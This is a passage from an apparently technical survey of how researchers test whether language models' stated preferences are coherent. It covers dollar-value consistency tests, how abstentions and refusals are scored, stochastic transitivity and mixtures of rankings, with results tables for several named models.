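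They asked two kinds of question:

- An item query gives no price and asks for the most the user would pay for an item.
- An offer-pair query gives two items with their prices, and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the offers equally good. A positive answer means that the second offer is better and could cost more.

Ford and colleagues connect the two kinds of question by assuming that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an offer is worth the item's dollar value minus its price. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the listed prices are $300 and $320. The offers are then worth $100 and $130, so the answer to the offer-pair query should be +$30. If the model answers −$20, its answers to the two kinds of question differ by $50 and favour different flights.

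Their overall score uses the dollar values that best fit the answers, one per item, with no assumption about how an item's features affect its value. The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mean answer to each question and the answer the fitted values imply. In the flight example, the best-fitting values are $416.67 and $433.33. The three answers they imply each differ from the model's by $16.67, so the RMSE is $16.67.

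Random variation between calls would produce some error even if the underlying averages were consistent. A bootstrap test estimates how much:

1. For each question, subtract the mean from the model's answers, which leaves only their scatter.
2. Draw a new set of answers at random from this scatter, with replacement, and add them to the answer that the fitted values imply. The new data are consistent apart from noise.
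3. Fit new dollar values to these data and compute the RMSE.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and see how often the simulated RMSE is at least as large as the real one.

The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each, giving nine groups of questions. There were 300 questions, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs of offers. Ford and colleagues asked each of six models every question 15 times, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. Because they ran nine tests for each model, they counted a group as inconsistent only if its p-value was at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056.

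Five of the six models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The average RMSE was $8 to $18 for flights, $38 to $142 for monthly rents and $104 to $247 for a night in a hotel. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of the average listed price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
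| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

Qwen passed more tests than the others largely because its answers were noisier. In one apartment group its RMSE was $67, but noise alone would have produced an error at least that large 38% of the time, so it passed. Claude Opus 4.8 had an RMSE of only $28 with the same description and clearly failed. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor way to rank the models, and Qwen's RMSE is partly noise.

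The hotel errors are harder to compare with the rest. For each hotel group, the fit used 23 questions and adjusted three dollar values, one per item. For each flight group, it used 38 questions and adjusted 19 values. If the disagreements were random noise, this difference would make the hotel RMSE about 1.3 times the flight RMSE. It is at least four times as large for every model, so something else must contribute. Hotel prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night for rooms rated from half a star to five stars, and the assumption about money is least plausible over such a wide range.

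### Where the dollar values disagree

Two local tests show where the answers disagree. The path test compares a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer. The item test compares the direct answer with the one implied by two item queries, as in the flight example. A comparison fails if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, so about 5% would fail by chance. A comparison counts as a supported reversal if the two estimates favour different offers and both clearly differ from zero.

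| Model | Path test failures (of 96) | Path reversals | Item test failures (of 48) | Item reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

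The item test failed more often than the path test for every model, so changing the kind of question caused more failures than changing the route. Qwen's 6.2% failure rate on the path test is about what chance would produce.

The hotel answers had far larger dollar errors than the flight answers, but fewer reversals. Across the six models, the item test found one supported reversal in 72 hotel comparisons, although the disagreement was clearly at least a quarter of the average price in 37 of them. It found 12 reversals in 108 flight comparisons. A study that recorded only which offer the model favoured would have rated the hotel answers as more coherent.

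Small errors can also add up. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues changed one feature, such as travel time, in smaller and smaller steps, and compared the sum of a model's answers for the steps with its direct answer for the whole change. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average disagreement rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. With sixteen steps, it was between 10% and 17% for the other five models. Pricing any small improvement at a round $10 would produce this pattern, but the check used only four paths and doesn't identify the cause.

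A failed test shows that no quasi-linear dollar utility fits the answers, but another kind of utility function might still fit. Someone with a firm budget of $300 a night might pay at most $300 for either a four-star or a five-star room, yet clearly prefer the five-star room when both cost $200. That person would fail the item test without being incoherent. Quasi-linearity rules out such budgets, along with any effect of wealth on what a dollar is worth. Budgets can't explain all the failures, though, because some of the path failures involve modest price differences and no item queries.

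The descriptions also leave a lot unspecified. A wish to keep the fare low doesn't determine what an hour of travel time is worth, so the model has to supply a figure. It answered each question in a separate call, with no record of its other answers. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so some of the disagreement may be due to those wordings.

Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. What people say they would pay is known to shift with the framing of the question, and they might also answer the same 300 questions inconsistently. Ford and colleagues suggest asking the people whose preferences the model is meant to represent. That would show whether a 20% error on hotels is unusual, and which kind of question comes closer to what those people want.

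## Abstentions, ties and refusals

Most of the scores so far assume that the model picks an option from every pair. If allowed, a model may instead call the options equal, reply that it can't compare them, or decline to choose. How these abstentions are scored can matter as much as the answers themselves, because a model that abstains on every pair never contradicts itself.

### What a missing answer can mean

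Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether it would rather visit Athens or Sparta, and the program records no choice. This could happen for at least five reasons, and a follow-up can help identify each one.

| Reason | In this case | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The two trips are equally good | Improve one trip slightly, and the model should choose it |
| Incomparability | Neither trip is better, and they are not equally good | Improve one trip slightly, and the model may still not choose |
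| Ignorance | The model lacks a fact that would settle the matter, such as the month of travel | Supply the fact |
| Refusal on policy grounds | The developer has told the model not to take sides | Ask about a pair on the same topic in which one option is plainly better |
| Parsing failure | The model chose, but the program could not read the reply | Read the reply |

If the model picked an option but the parser couldn't read its answer, the result isn't really an abstention. A refusal on policy grounds reveals little about how the model would compare the options. Such refusals also cluster by topic. For instance, some system prompts let the model ignore the required format when a political question forces a partisan answer. A preference graph about politics may therefore have many more gaps than one about holidays, even if the model's preferences are equally complete on both topics.

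### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that some options are incomparable. Suppose a model declines to choose between a week in Athens and a week in Sparta. The experimenter adds a $10 voucher to the Athens trip, checks that the model prefers the trip with the voucher to the one without, and then offers the improved trip against Sparta. A model that was indifferent between the original trips should now prefer Athens. If the model still declines to choose, it was not indifferent, provided that its preferences are transitive and it noticed the voucher.

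The test is weak when differences are too small to notice. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. A person may prefer the first cup, with one cube, to the last, with five, yet be unable to taste the difference between any two neighbours. That person is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last, so their indifference isn't transitive.

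Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. Each option has a utility u, and there is a threshold δ, the smallest difference that the chooser notices. The chooser prefers A to B only if

u(A) > u(B) + δ.

Suppose a model prefers cheaper flights but calls two fares equal if they are within $10 of each other. It ties $200 with $206 and $206 with $212, yet prefers $200 to $212. Nothing is wrong with these answers, and they match the pattern that Brocai and Becker found in nearly all of their intransitive triples.

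A threshold can also make the small-improvement test give the wrong result. Suppose the Athens trip is worth $495 to the model and the Sparta trip $500, and the model abstains when two values differ by less than $10. It will still abstain if a $2 voucher is added to the Athens trip, even though it may prefer Athens with the voucher to Athens without it, since that comparison is obvious. To rule this out, the experimenter can raise the voucher in steps, first on one trip and then on the other, and record the range over which the model abstains. A threshold of $10 produces a range $20 wide for any pair of trips. If the model abstains over a range of $20 for two similar beach holidays but $600 for Athens and Sparta, a threshold is a poor explanation for the second result.

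GPT-4o had no stable choice between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Because these offers are so far apart, the range over which it had no stable choice could be anywhere from a few dollars to nearly $9,000 wide. Only offers much closer to $3,000 could distinguish indifference from incomparability.

Existing answers can sometimes provide evidence that a model abstains for reasons other than small differences between options. Suppose the model prefers a $200 flight to a $215 flight and the $215 flight to a $230 one, but declines to compare any of them with a train ticket. If the model abstained only when options differed by $10 or less, the train ticket would have to be within $10 of both $200 and $230, which is impossible. The same holds for any threshold δ. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, then A and C are more than 2δ apart, and no other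 option can be within δ of both.

### Scoring one abstention

In the five-option example, nine answers fit the order A, B, C, D, E and the tenth is E over A. Suppose the model instead abstains from comparing A and E. There are four common ways to code the abstention.

| Coding rule | Abstention on A and E only | Abstention on all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 0 (undefined) |
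| Half an arrow each way | 0.5 of 10 (5%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| A full arrow each way | 1 of 11 (9%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Count it as a fault | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The same nine answers and one abstention can therefore score from 0% to 10%. At 10%, the abstention adds as much to the score as the contradictory answer it replaced. Half arrows and full arrows both run in two directions, and every ranking contradicts one of them, so even a model that is indifferent between all five options gets the highest reversal share possible for a set of arrows.

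None of these rules takes account of which pair the model abstains on. An abstention on C and D would get the same scores as one on A and E. But C and D are neighbours in the ranking, so the other nine answers fit a ranking with either one above the other. An abstention on A and E is stranger, because the model prefers A to B and B to E. If the abstention means that neither A nor E is better, transitivity fails. If it is a policy refusal or a parsing failure, the model may well prefer A to E, which would be consistent with its other answers.

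*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a scoring rule that can detect this difference. It scores a triple only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over E, and the triple passes only if the third comparison confirms the order. Under this rule, the abstention on A and E makes three triples fail, one for each option between them, which matches the number of cyclic triads in the original example. An abstention on C and D causes no failures, because no chain of answers connects them.

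Experimenters can also penalise contradictions and ties differently. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (*Compare without Despair*, 2024) hired people to compare summaries written by two language models. Each person saw five different pairs of summaries of the same text and could answer "no preference". If they favoured each model at least once, their consistency score was 0. Otherwise, it was the share of the five answers that expressed a preference. Three votes for one model and two ties score 0.6, while four votes for one model and one for the other score 0. Five ties also score 0, so a person who sees no difference gets the same score as one who keeps switching between the models.

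### What a gap costs in edit distance

Edit distance, the number of arrows to remove or add to reach a complete ranking, makes an abstention cheaper than a contradiction. For a graph with m arrows between N pairs of options and a minimum of f reversals, niplav's count gives

distance = 2f + N − m.

The contradiction in the five-option example takes two edits to fix, while a missing arrow or a two-way arrow takes one. Adding an opposite arrow to a perfect ranking raises m by one. Any ranking contradicts one of the two directions, so f also rises by one, and the distance is 2 − 1 = 1.

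A missing arrow and a two-way arrow therefore add the same amount to the edit distance, although they mean different things. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses arrows in both directions for indifference and no arrow for incomparability. If a model abstains on all ten pairs of five options, the distance is 10 whether abstentions are coded as missing or two-way arrows. The largest possible distance for ten forced choices is 6, because at most three choices need to be reversed and each reversal adds 2. All 120 rankings are equally close to an empty graph, so minimising edit distance does not single out any of them.

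The minimum feedback arc set gives the opposite result for an empty graph. Its size is 0, the same as for a perfect ranking, because a graph without arrows has no cycles. Neither result is satisfactory. Edit distance combines incompleteness and contradiction in a single total, so a distance of 10 could come from five reversals in a complete graph or from ten pairs without an answer. Reporting f and N − m separately avoids this problem when each pair has at most one arrow.

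An experimenter who regards ties as coherent can change the target to graphs that match rankings with ties, which niplav also defines. There are 541 of these for five options. A graph with a two-way arrow between C and D needs no edits to reach the nearest one, because a ranking with C and D in joint third place fits every answer. A two-way arrow between A and E still needs one edit. For incomparability, the natural target is a partial order, which must be transitive but may leave pairs unconnected. A missing arrow between C and D again needs no edits, while a missing arrow between A and E needs one.

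### Coverage and bounds

Coverage is the share of pairs on which the model picks an option. A coherence score means little without it. Suppose two models face the five-option questions. One answers all ten, and its only inconsistent answer is E over A, so its reversal share is 10%. The other abstains only on the pair A and E, so its coverage is 90%, and its reversal share is 0%. On the nine pairs that both models answered, both have a reversal share of 0%. The models differ in their willingness to answer, but these results don't show that the second is more coherent.

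Scores should be compared on pairs that all the models answered. But this set shrinks as more models are added, and a single model that refuses every political question can remove that whole topic. The remaining pairs are also likely to be the easy ones. Publishing the coverage for each topic, and separately for close and distant pairs, helps readers see what is missing.

The experimenter can also bound the effect of the gaps by filling in the missing arrows in the way that requires the fewest reversals, and then in the way that requires the most. For the lower bound, the experimenter takes the ranking that best fits the answered pairs and points every missing arrow from the higher-ranked item to the lower-ranked one, which leaves the minimum number of reversals at f. At worst, that ranking contradicts every new arrow too, so the minimum cannot exceed f + a, where a is the number of abstentions.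 If there are only a few gaps, a program can find the exact maximum by trying all 2<sup>a</sup> ways to fill them.

| Missing answers | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0% | 10% |
| C and D | 0% | 0% |
| All ten pairs | 0% | 30% |

Neither possible answer for the missing comparison between C and D would create a contradiction, so the lower and upper bounds are equal. Unlike the results under the four coding rules, the bounds depend on which pair the model abstains on.

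The bounds are often wide in larger experiments. Suppose a model answers 150 of the 190 pairs among 20 options, and its best ranking contradicts six of those answers. The share of contradicted answers is then 4%, with a coverage of 79%. If the model had answered all 190 pairs, the share would be between 3% (6/190) and 24% (46/190). If coin flips settled the 40 missing pairs, the same ranking would contradict 26 answers on average, so the expected share would be at most 14%. A second model that answers every pair and has a share of 10% could therefore be more or less coherent than this one.

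These bounds describe how incoherent the model's answers could have been under forced choice. If the model really can't compare the two options, it has no hidden preference to recover, and the upper bound describes how incoherent its answers might look if the experimenter made it choose.

### Offering "unknown" as an answer

How often a model abstains depends heavily on whether the prompt offers abstention as an option. How often it should abstain about its own preferences is hard to know, because there are no known correct answers to compare against. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about another person's preferences. Each model was given a list of the person's stated preferences among 100 items and asked which of two items the person preferred. A pair is comparable if a chain of stated preferences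 leads from one item to the other. If no chain exists, the pair is incomparable, and the right answer is that the preference can't be determined.

Hosseini and colleagues asked the question in two formats. One was open-ended and did not mention that the answer might be unknown. The other was multiple choice and included the option "there is not enough information to decide". The table gives the share of correct answers when the list contained 150 comparisons. Each cell covers 30 questions, and the comparable pairs had a chain length of nine.

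| Model | Incomparable, free answer | Incomparable, multiple choice | Comparable, free answer | Comparable, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the "unknown" option available, all four models answered every incomparable pair correctly. A model that always answered "unknown" would do equally well on those pairs, so a test that used only them would overstate the option's benefit. The comparable pairs suggest that three of the models were close to always answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every comparable pair correctly without the option, but only a third of them with it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did poorly in both formats because they searched for a chain, missed it, and concluded that there was none.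 Under multiple choice they got two and four fewer answers right out of 30, which may be chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly gained from the option without losing anything.

The length of the chain and the density of the list explain many of the failures. All four models found every chain of length nine when the list had only 50 comparisons, and every chain of length three when it had 150. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better. Adding an "unknown" option can affect two models differently, so experimenters need to check a change in coverage on pairs where the model ought to answer.

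The models that did not abstain on incomparable pairs followed recognisable rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly compared the two items by how many others in the list each one beat or lost to. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did the same, sometimes assumed the list contained a typo, and sometimes acknowledged that no chain connected the two items but chose one anyway.

Models showed an even more regular pattern when comparing bundles of items. Suppose a person ranks ten dishes and we ask whether they would prefer their first and tenth choices or their second and third. The ranking doesn't settle this, because neither bundle is better item by item. Every model picked the bundle with the single best item in at least 80% of its answers, even when the other bundle had 20 items. Most answers didn't indicate that this was an assumption. In a further test with 60 such questions, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet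 4.5 never abstained at temperature 0 or 1.

Models that compare bundles by their best item, then by their next best, would earn a perfect coherence score, because this rule makes their answers transitive and complete. Yet those answers would go well beyond the information the models had about the person. If a model also uses a fixed rule to fill gaps in its own preferences, forced choices will show a ranking where an option to abstain might have shown incomparability.

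Hosseini and colleagues also provide evidence against splitting abstentions evenly. They asked models whether an item was among a person's top k choices when the item was in a tie that straddled the cut-off. When offered "yes", "no" and "uncertain", GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 40% of the time. In another prompt, they had the models list the top k items first and then answer only "yes" or "no". GPT-5.2 then answered "yes" 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did. The added list may have contributed to the shift, but neither model divided its answers evenly when it had no "uncertain" option.

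### Models that seldom abstain

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on moral and political issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power, which Germany has abandoned and France still uses. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one stance to support for the other. They could choose the midpoint to indicate indifference, but they could not support both stances.

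Asking each question twice, with the ends of such a scale reversed the second time, lets researchers sort answers into three groups. An answer is consistent if the model backs the same stance both times, indifferent if it picks the midpoint both times, and inconsistent if it changes sides. Nikolaev found that both large and small models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. When they did take a stance, they agreed strongly with one another.

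Models rarely choose the neutral answer but often contradict themselves, which suggests that some contradictions occur because the model has no preference. The scale lets a model express indifference but not "I can't compare these", so a model with no settled view must either call the stances equal or pick one. If it picks by position, reversing the scale will produce a contradiction. Adding a "cannot compare" option to the same questions would test this explanation. If it is right, models should choose that option more often on questions they had answered inconsistently than on those they had answered consistently.

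*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) also found that models rarely expressed indecision when choosing which patient should receive a kidney, whereas people did. *CLASH*, a collection of 345 high-stakes dilemmas seen from 3,795 personal perspectives, includes cases in which competing values leave the decision ambivalent. GPT-5 handled only 24% of these cases correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 51%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

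The order of the options can also affect whether the model answers at all. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), reordering the options on ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, made models switch between answering and abstaining. These switches were enough to change whether a model passed a threshold the researchers had set in advance. When a prompt lists "no preference" beside the two options, an order swap should therefore change the position of that option too. If the model picks Athens in one arrangement and abstains in another, recording only the pick would overstate coverage.

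### Indecision as conflict between priorities

A person may be unable to choose between two options because little is at stake or because too much is at stake. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag with one that will hit either the chooser's mother or 1,000 strangers. A forced choice records a preference for one option in both cases, and a random utility model treats both as a small difference between two scores.

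Flanigan and Si keep the two apart by adding up the support for each option separately. A person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, and each priority has a weight. Let s<sub>1</sub> be the weighted support for the first option and s<sub>2</sub> the weighted support for the second. The person is

- indifferent if the total, s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>, is below a threshold
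- conflicted if the total reaches that threshold but the difference between s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> is less than a set fraction of the total
- otherwise decided, in favour of the option with more support.

With both thresholds at 0.25, the model works like this:

| Support for each option | Total | Difference as a share of total | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.15 | 33% | Indifferent |
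| 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.85 | 6% | Conflicted |
| 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.55 | 64% | Decided |

The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from conflict here by the size of the improvement needed to settle the choice. Adding 0.10 to the stronger side is enough in the indifferent case, while the conflicted case needs about 0.22. The required improvement grows with the total support on both sides, so a person facing a grave dilemma can remain undecided after an improvement that would settle a trivial choice.

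People seem to experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices.

Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when an experimenter forces such a person to choose. A program learned the weights of five priorities from the person's pairwise answers, assuming that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, the person flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. But decisions based on those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the possible benefit on average, and 17% to 39% in the worst single case.

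With both thresholds at 0.4, dropping the undecided answers left an error of 0.34 after 100 questions, on a scale with a maximum of 2. A learner that recorded and used the abstentions had an error of 0.014. The error was still 0.16 for an idealised person who never abstained and whose forced answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An abstention helps because it implies that the support on the two sides is either small or nearly balanced, whereas a forced answer shows only which side won. Separating "no preference" from "cannot decide" added almost nothing, so a single abstention option may be enough for estimating weights. These gains come from simulations in which people report their indecision accurately and the program picks the most useful questions. Real respondents might also abstain to save effort.

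Some priorities can't be applied to one pair at a time. A person who wants a rule to spread harm fairly between groups can't tell whether to spare one patient without knowing what happens to the others. Flanigan and Si note that answers based on such priorities can form cycles. The cycle would then come from asking about isolated cases, even though the person has a coherent view of the whole rule.

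Whether language models have anything like competing priorities is an open question. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. For example, suppose an agent scores each option with a weighted sum, 0.6 times its safety plus 0.4 times its savings. The agent either prefers one of two options or scores them equally, and the smallest improvement to either breaks a tie, so the small-improvement test would never classify the agent as conflicted.

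Chawla and colleagues offer a different account of plural preferences, in which a model's cycles come from a mixture of several consistent orderings. If each answer follows one ordering, the model should choose firmly every time, even when it is allowed to abstain, but its choice should sometimes change between repeats. If the priorities instead compete within a single answer, as in Flanigan and Si's account of people, the model should abstain on those same pairs once the prompt allows it. Repeating each question with and without an abstention option would help to distinguish the two explanations.

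## Telling incoherence from random error

A model with one fixed ranking still produces cycles if some of its answers are slips. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, and the model answers each of the three pairs in line with it with probability p, independently of the other two. The answers form a cycle in two cases: when only the answer about A and C goes against the ranking, and when only that answer agrees with it. The probability of a cycle is therefore

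p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If p is 90%, 9% of triples are cyclic. If p is 60%, 24% are cyclic, barely below the 25% that coin flips produce.

Random error can make a model with a consistent ranking look much like one whose preferences form a cycle. If a model ranks A over B over C but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair only 60% of the time, one round of questions about the three pairs produces a cycle 24% of the time. If it instead picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, a round produces a cycle 28% of the time. An experimenter would need about a thousand such triples to tell 28% from 24% reliably.

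### What repetition and temperature do

Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer separates the two models. The table gives the chance that the three majority answers form a cycle.

| Answers per pair | Ranking, followed 60% of the time | Cycle, followed 60% of the time | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 11 | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| 101 | 2% | 94% | 25% |

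Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model misreads option C the same way every time, the majority answer will reflect that misreading.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect to repetition. When the answer is a single token, a temperature of T divides the log-odds of the choice by T. A choice the model makes 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 becomes 69% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. One answer at temperature 0 is therefore the answer most samples would give if the question were repeated very many times. This requires fewer samples, but it hides the margin, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference both become 100%. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature changes the reasoning too, and the equivalence no longer holds.

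*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) gives an example of noise that averages out. A judge model scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores tracked the responses' known levels equally well at all three temperatures (rank correlation about 0.88). The responses came from three widely spaced levels, so this is weak evidence that noise also averages out when options are close.

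Jee and Shaw ran their models at temperature 0, and the models' film choices still contained cycles. They also shuffled the order of the two films on every query, so some of those cycles may come from order effects that look random in the pooled data.

### Why coin flips are a weak baseline

Beating coin flips shows only that a model has some preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, when OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B preferred A to B and B to C, they almost always preferred A to C. Qwen 3 8B had the lowest share, at 95.7%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If there are no ties, a score of 95.7% means that about 1.5% of triples are cyclic. A model would get this score if it had a fixed ranking but chose the lower-ranked option at random 1.5% of the time, or if it made no random errors but had a few truly cyclic preferences.

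A better baseline is a simulated chooser with one scale and a realistic amount of noise. One such chooser produced more cycles than Jee and Shaw's models, but it may have been too noisy, because it drew new noise for every question while models at temperature 0 mostly repeat their answers.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

When a model's answers vary between repeats, transitivity has to be defined as a condition on probabilities. Suppose the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

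- Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate version, in which the probability of picking A over C must exceed the smaller of the probabilities of picking A over B and B over C, unless all three are equal. If the model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C more than 60% of the time to meet this condition.

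| A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 55% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 70% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 85% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The weak condition tests whether the majority choices fit a ranking, with ties allowed. The strong condition tests whether the probabilities could have come from one utility scale with equal, independent noise on every option. On such a scale, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and a wider gap never makes a choice less certain.

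A sensible chooser can fail the strong condition. Suppose the model picks the trip to Athens over the trip to Sparta half the time, and always picks Athens with a $10 voucher over Athens without one. The strong condition then requires it to pick Athens with the voucher over Sparta every time, but $10 should hardly affect that choice.

Unequal noise has the same effect. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in Thurstone's model, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for the others. The AI model then picks A over B 62% of the time, B over C 76% and A over C 74%. The strong condition fails because 74% is below 76%, even though the underlying ranking is fixed.

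Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find a violation of weak transitivity does not show that it holds. The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment will tend to pass. Toyoda's test instead assumes that at least one triple violates the condition. It measures how badly the answers fit the nearest violation in each triple and takes the smallest of these values, which must exceed 4.23 to confirm transitivity at the 5% level.

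This standard is hard to meet. If a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C 60 times out of 100 each, the value is 4.03, which is slightly too low to meet it. With ten answers per pair, the model would have to pick A over C at least nine times. Experiments that ask each question ten times can therefore rarely confirm transitivity among close options.

### A bootstrap test for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues test the strong condition. Their test compares the real answers with simulated answers from a chooser that has one scale and independent noise:

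1. For each option, average its share of wins over all its pairs. This is its Borda score. Sort the options by it.
2. For every triple A, B, C in that order, find how far the share for A over C falls below the larger of the other two shares, counting 0 if it doesn't. With shares of 70%, 80% and 75%, the shortfall is 5 points. Average the shortfalls over all triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the win share for a pair from the gap between its Borda scores. The curve can have any shape as long as it gives 50% for a gap of zero and never falls as the gap grows.
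4. Simulate a new set of answers from the curve, with the same number of answers for each pair, and compute the average shortfall again.
5. Repeat step 4 a thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulations with a shortfall at least as large as the real one.

The simulations are necessary because random variation pushes some of the shares for A over C too low, which produces some shortfall even with a perfect scale.

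The test covered seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The tasks were the two factual ones on cities and isotopes, a comparison of jokes, and the Moral Machine dilemmas. Each task had 50 options and covered all 1,225 pairs, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. The program labelled the options with random letters.

Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test. To rule out wording and order as the cause, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of the two, and the excess shortfall remained in all eight. Its size varied by model and task, with a median of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, 2.6 for GPT-OSS 20B on the same task, and 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

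An excess of 0.02 points is too small to matter, however low its p-value. It might come from the test itself, because the curve uses gaps between Borda scores to approximate gaps between utilities, and this approximation works best when the options are close together. The larger figures are hard to explain this way.

Violations of the strong condition rule out a single scale with the same independent noise on every option, but not a single ranking, because unequal noise can also cause them. The Thurstone models that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gave each option its own standard deviation, so these violations don't rule out models of that kind. The test of the weak condition checks for cycles directly, whereas a set of answers can fail the strong condition without containing any cycles.

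### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several consistent rankings and that its cycles come from combining them. Majority votes among as few as three voters can likewise form a cycle, even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

| Voter | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
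| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | None | A | B | C |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that drew one of these three rankings at random for each answer would make each choice in the cycle two thirds of the time.

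If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three choices in a cycle can add up to at most 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total is 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Firmer cycles are possible if the vote takes place within each answer. *TAME* (2026), which concerns systems that improve themselves step by step, gives an example with three prompts that score differently in three categories:

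- A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3
- B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6
- C scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9.

A rule that prefers whichever prompt wins in more categories picks B over A, C over B and A over C every time, although all three prompts have the same average score. A system that used the rule to accept changes could cycle through the three prompts forever. A judge that applied the same rule to accuracy, style and brevity would produce a cycle without any randomness.

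### Fitting a mixture of rankings

Language models might plausibly contain several rankings, since they learn from text by millions of authors and from feedback by many annotators. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". To test the idea, they fitted a mixture with up to five components, each with its own Bradley–Terry scale. For every answer the simulated chooser first draws a component, then follows its scale. Each component also has a random-choice parameter α, because models facing hard dilemmas often say they are picking at random. Within a component, the probability of choosing A over B is

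α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>),

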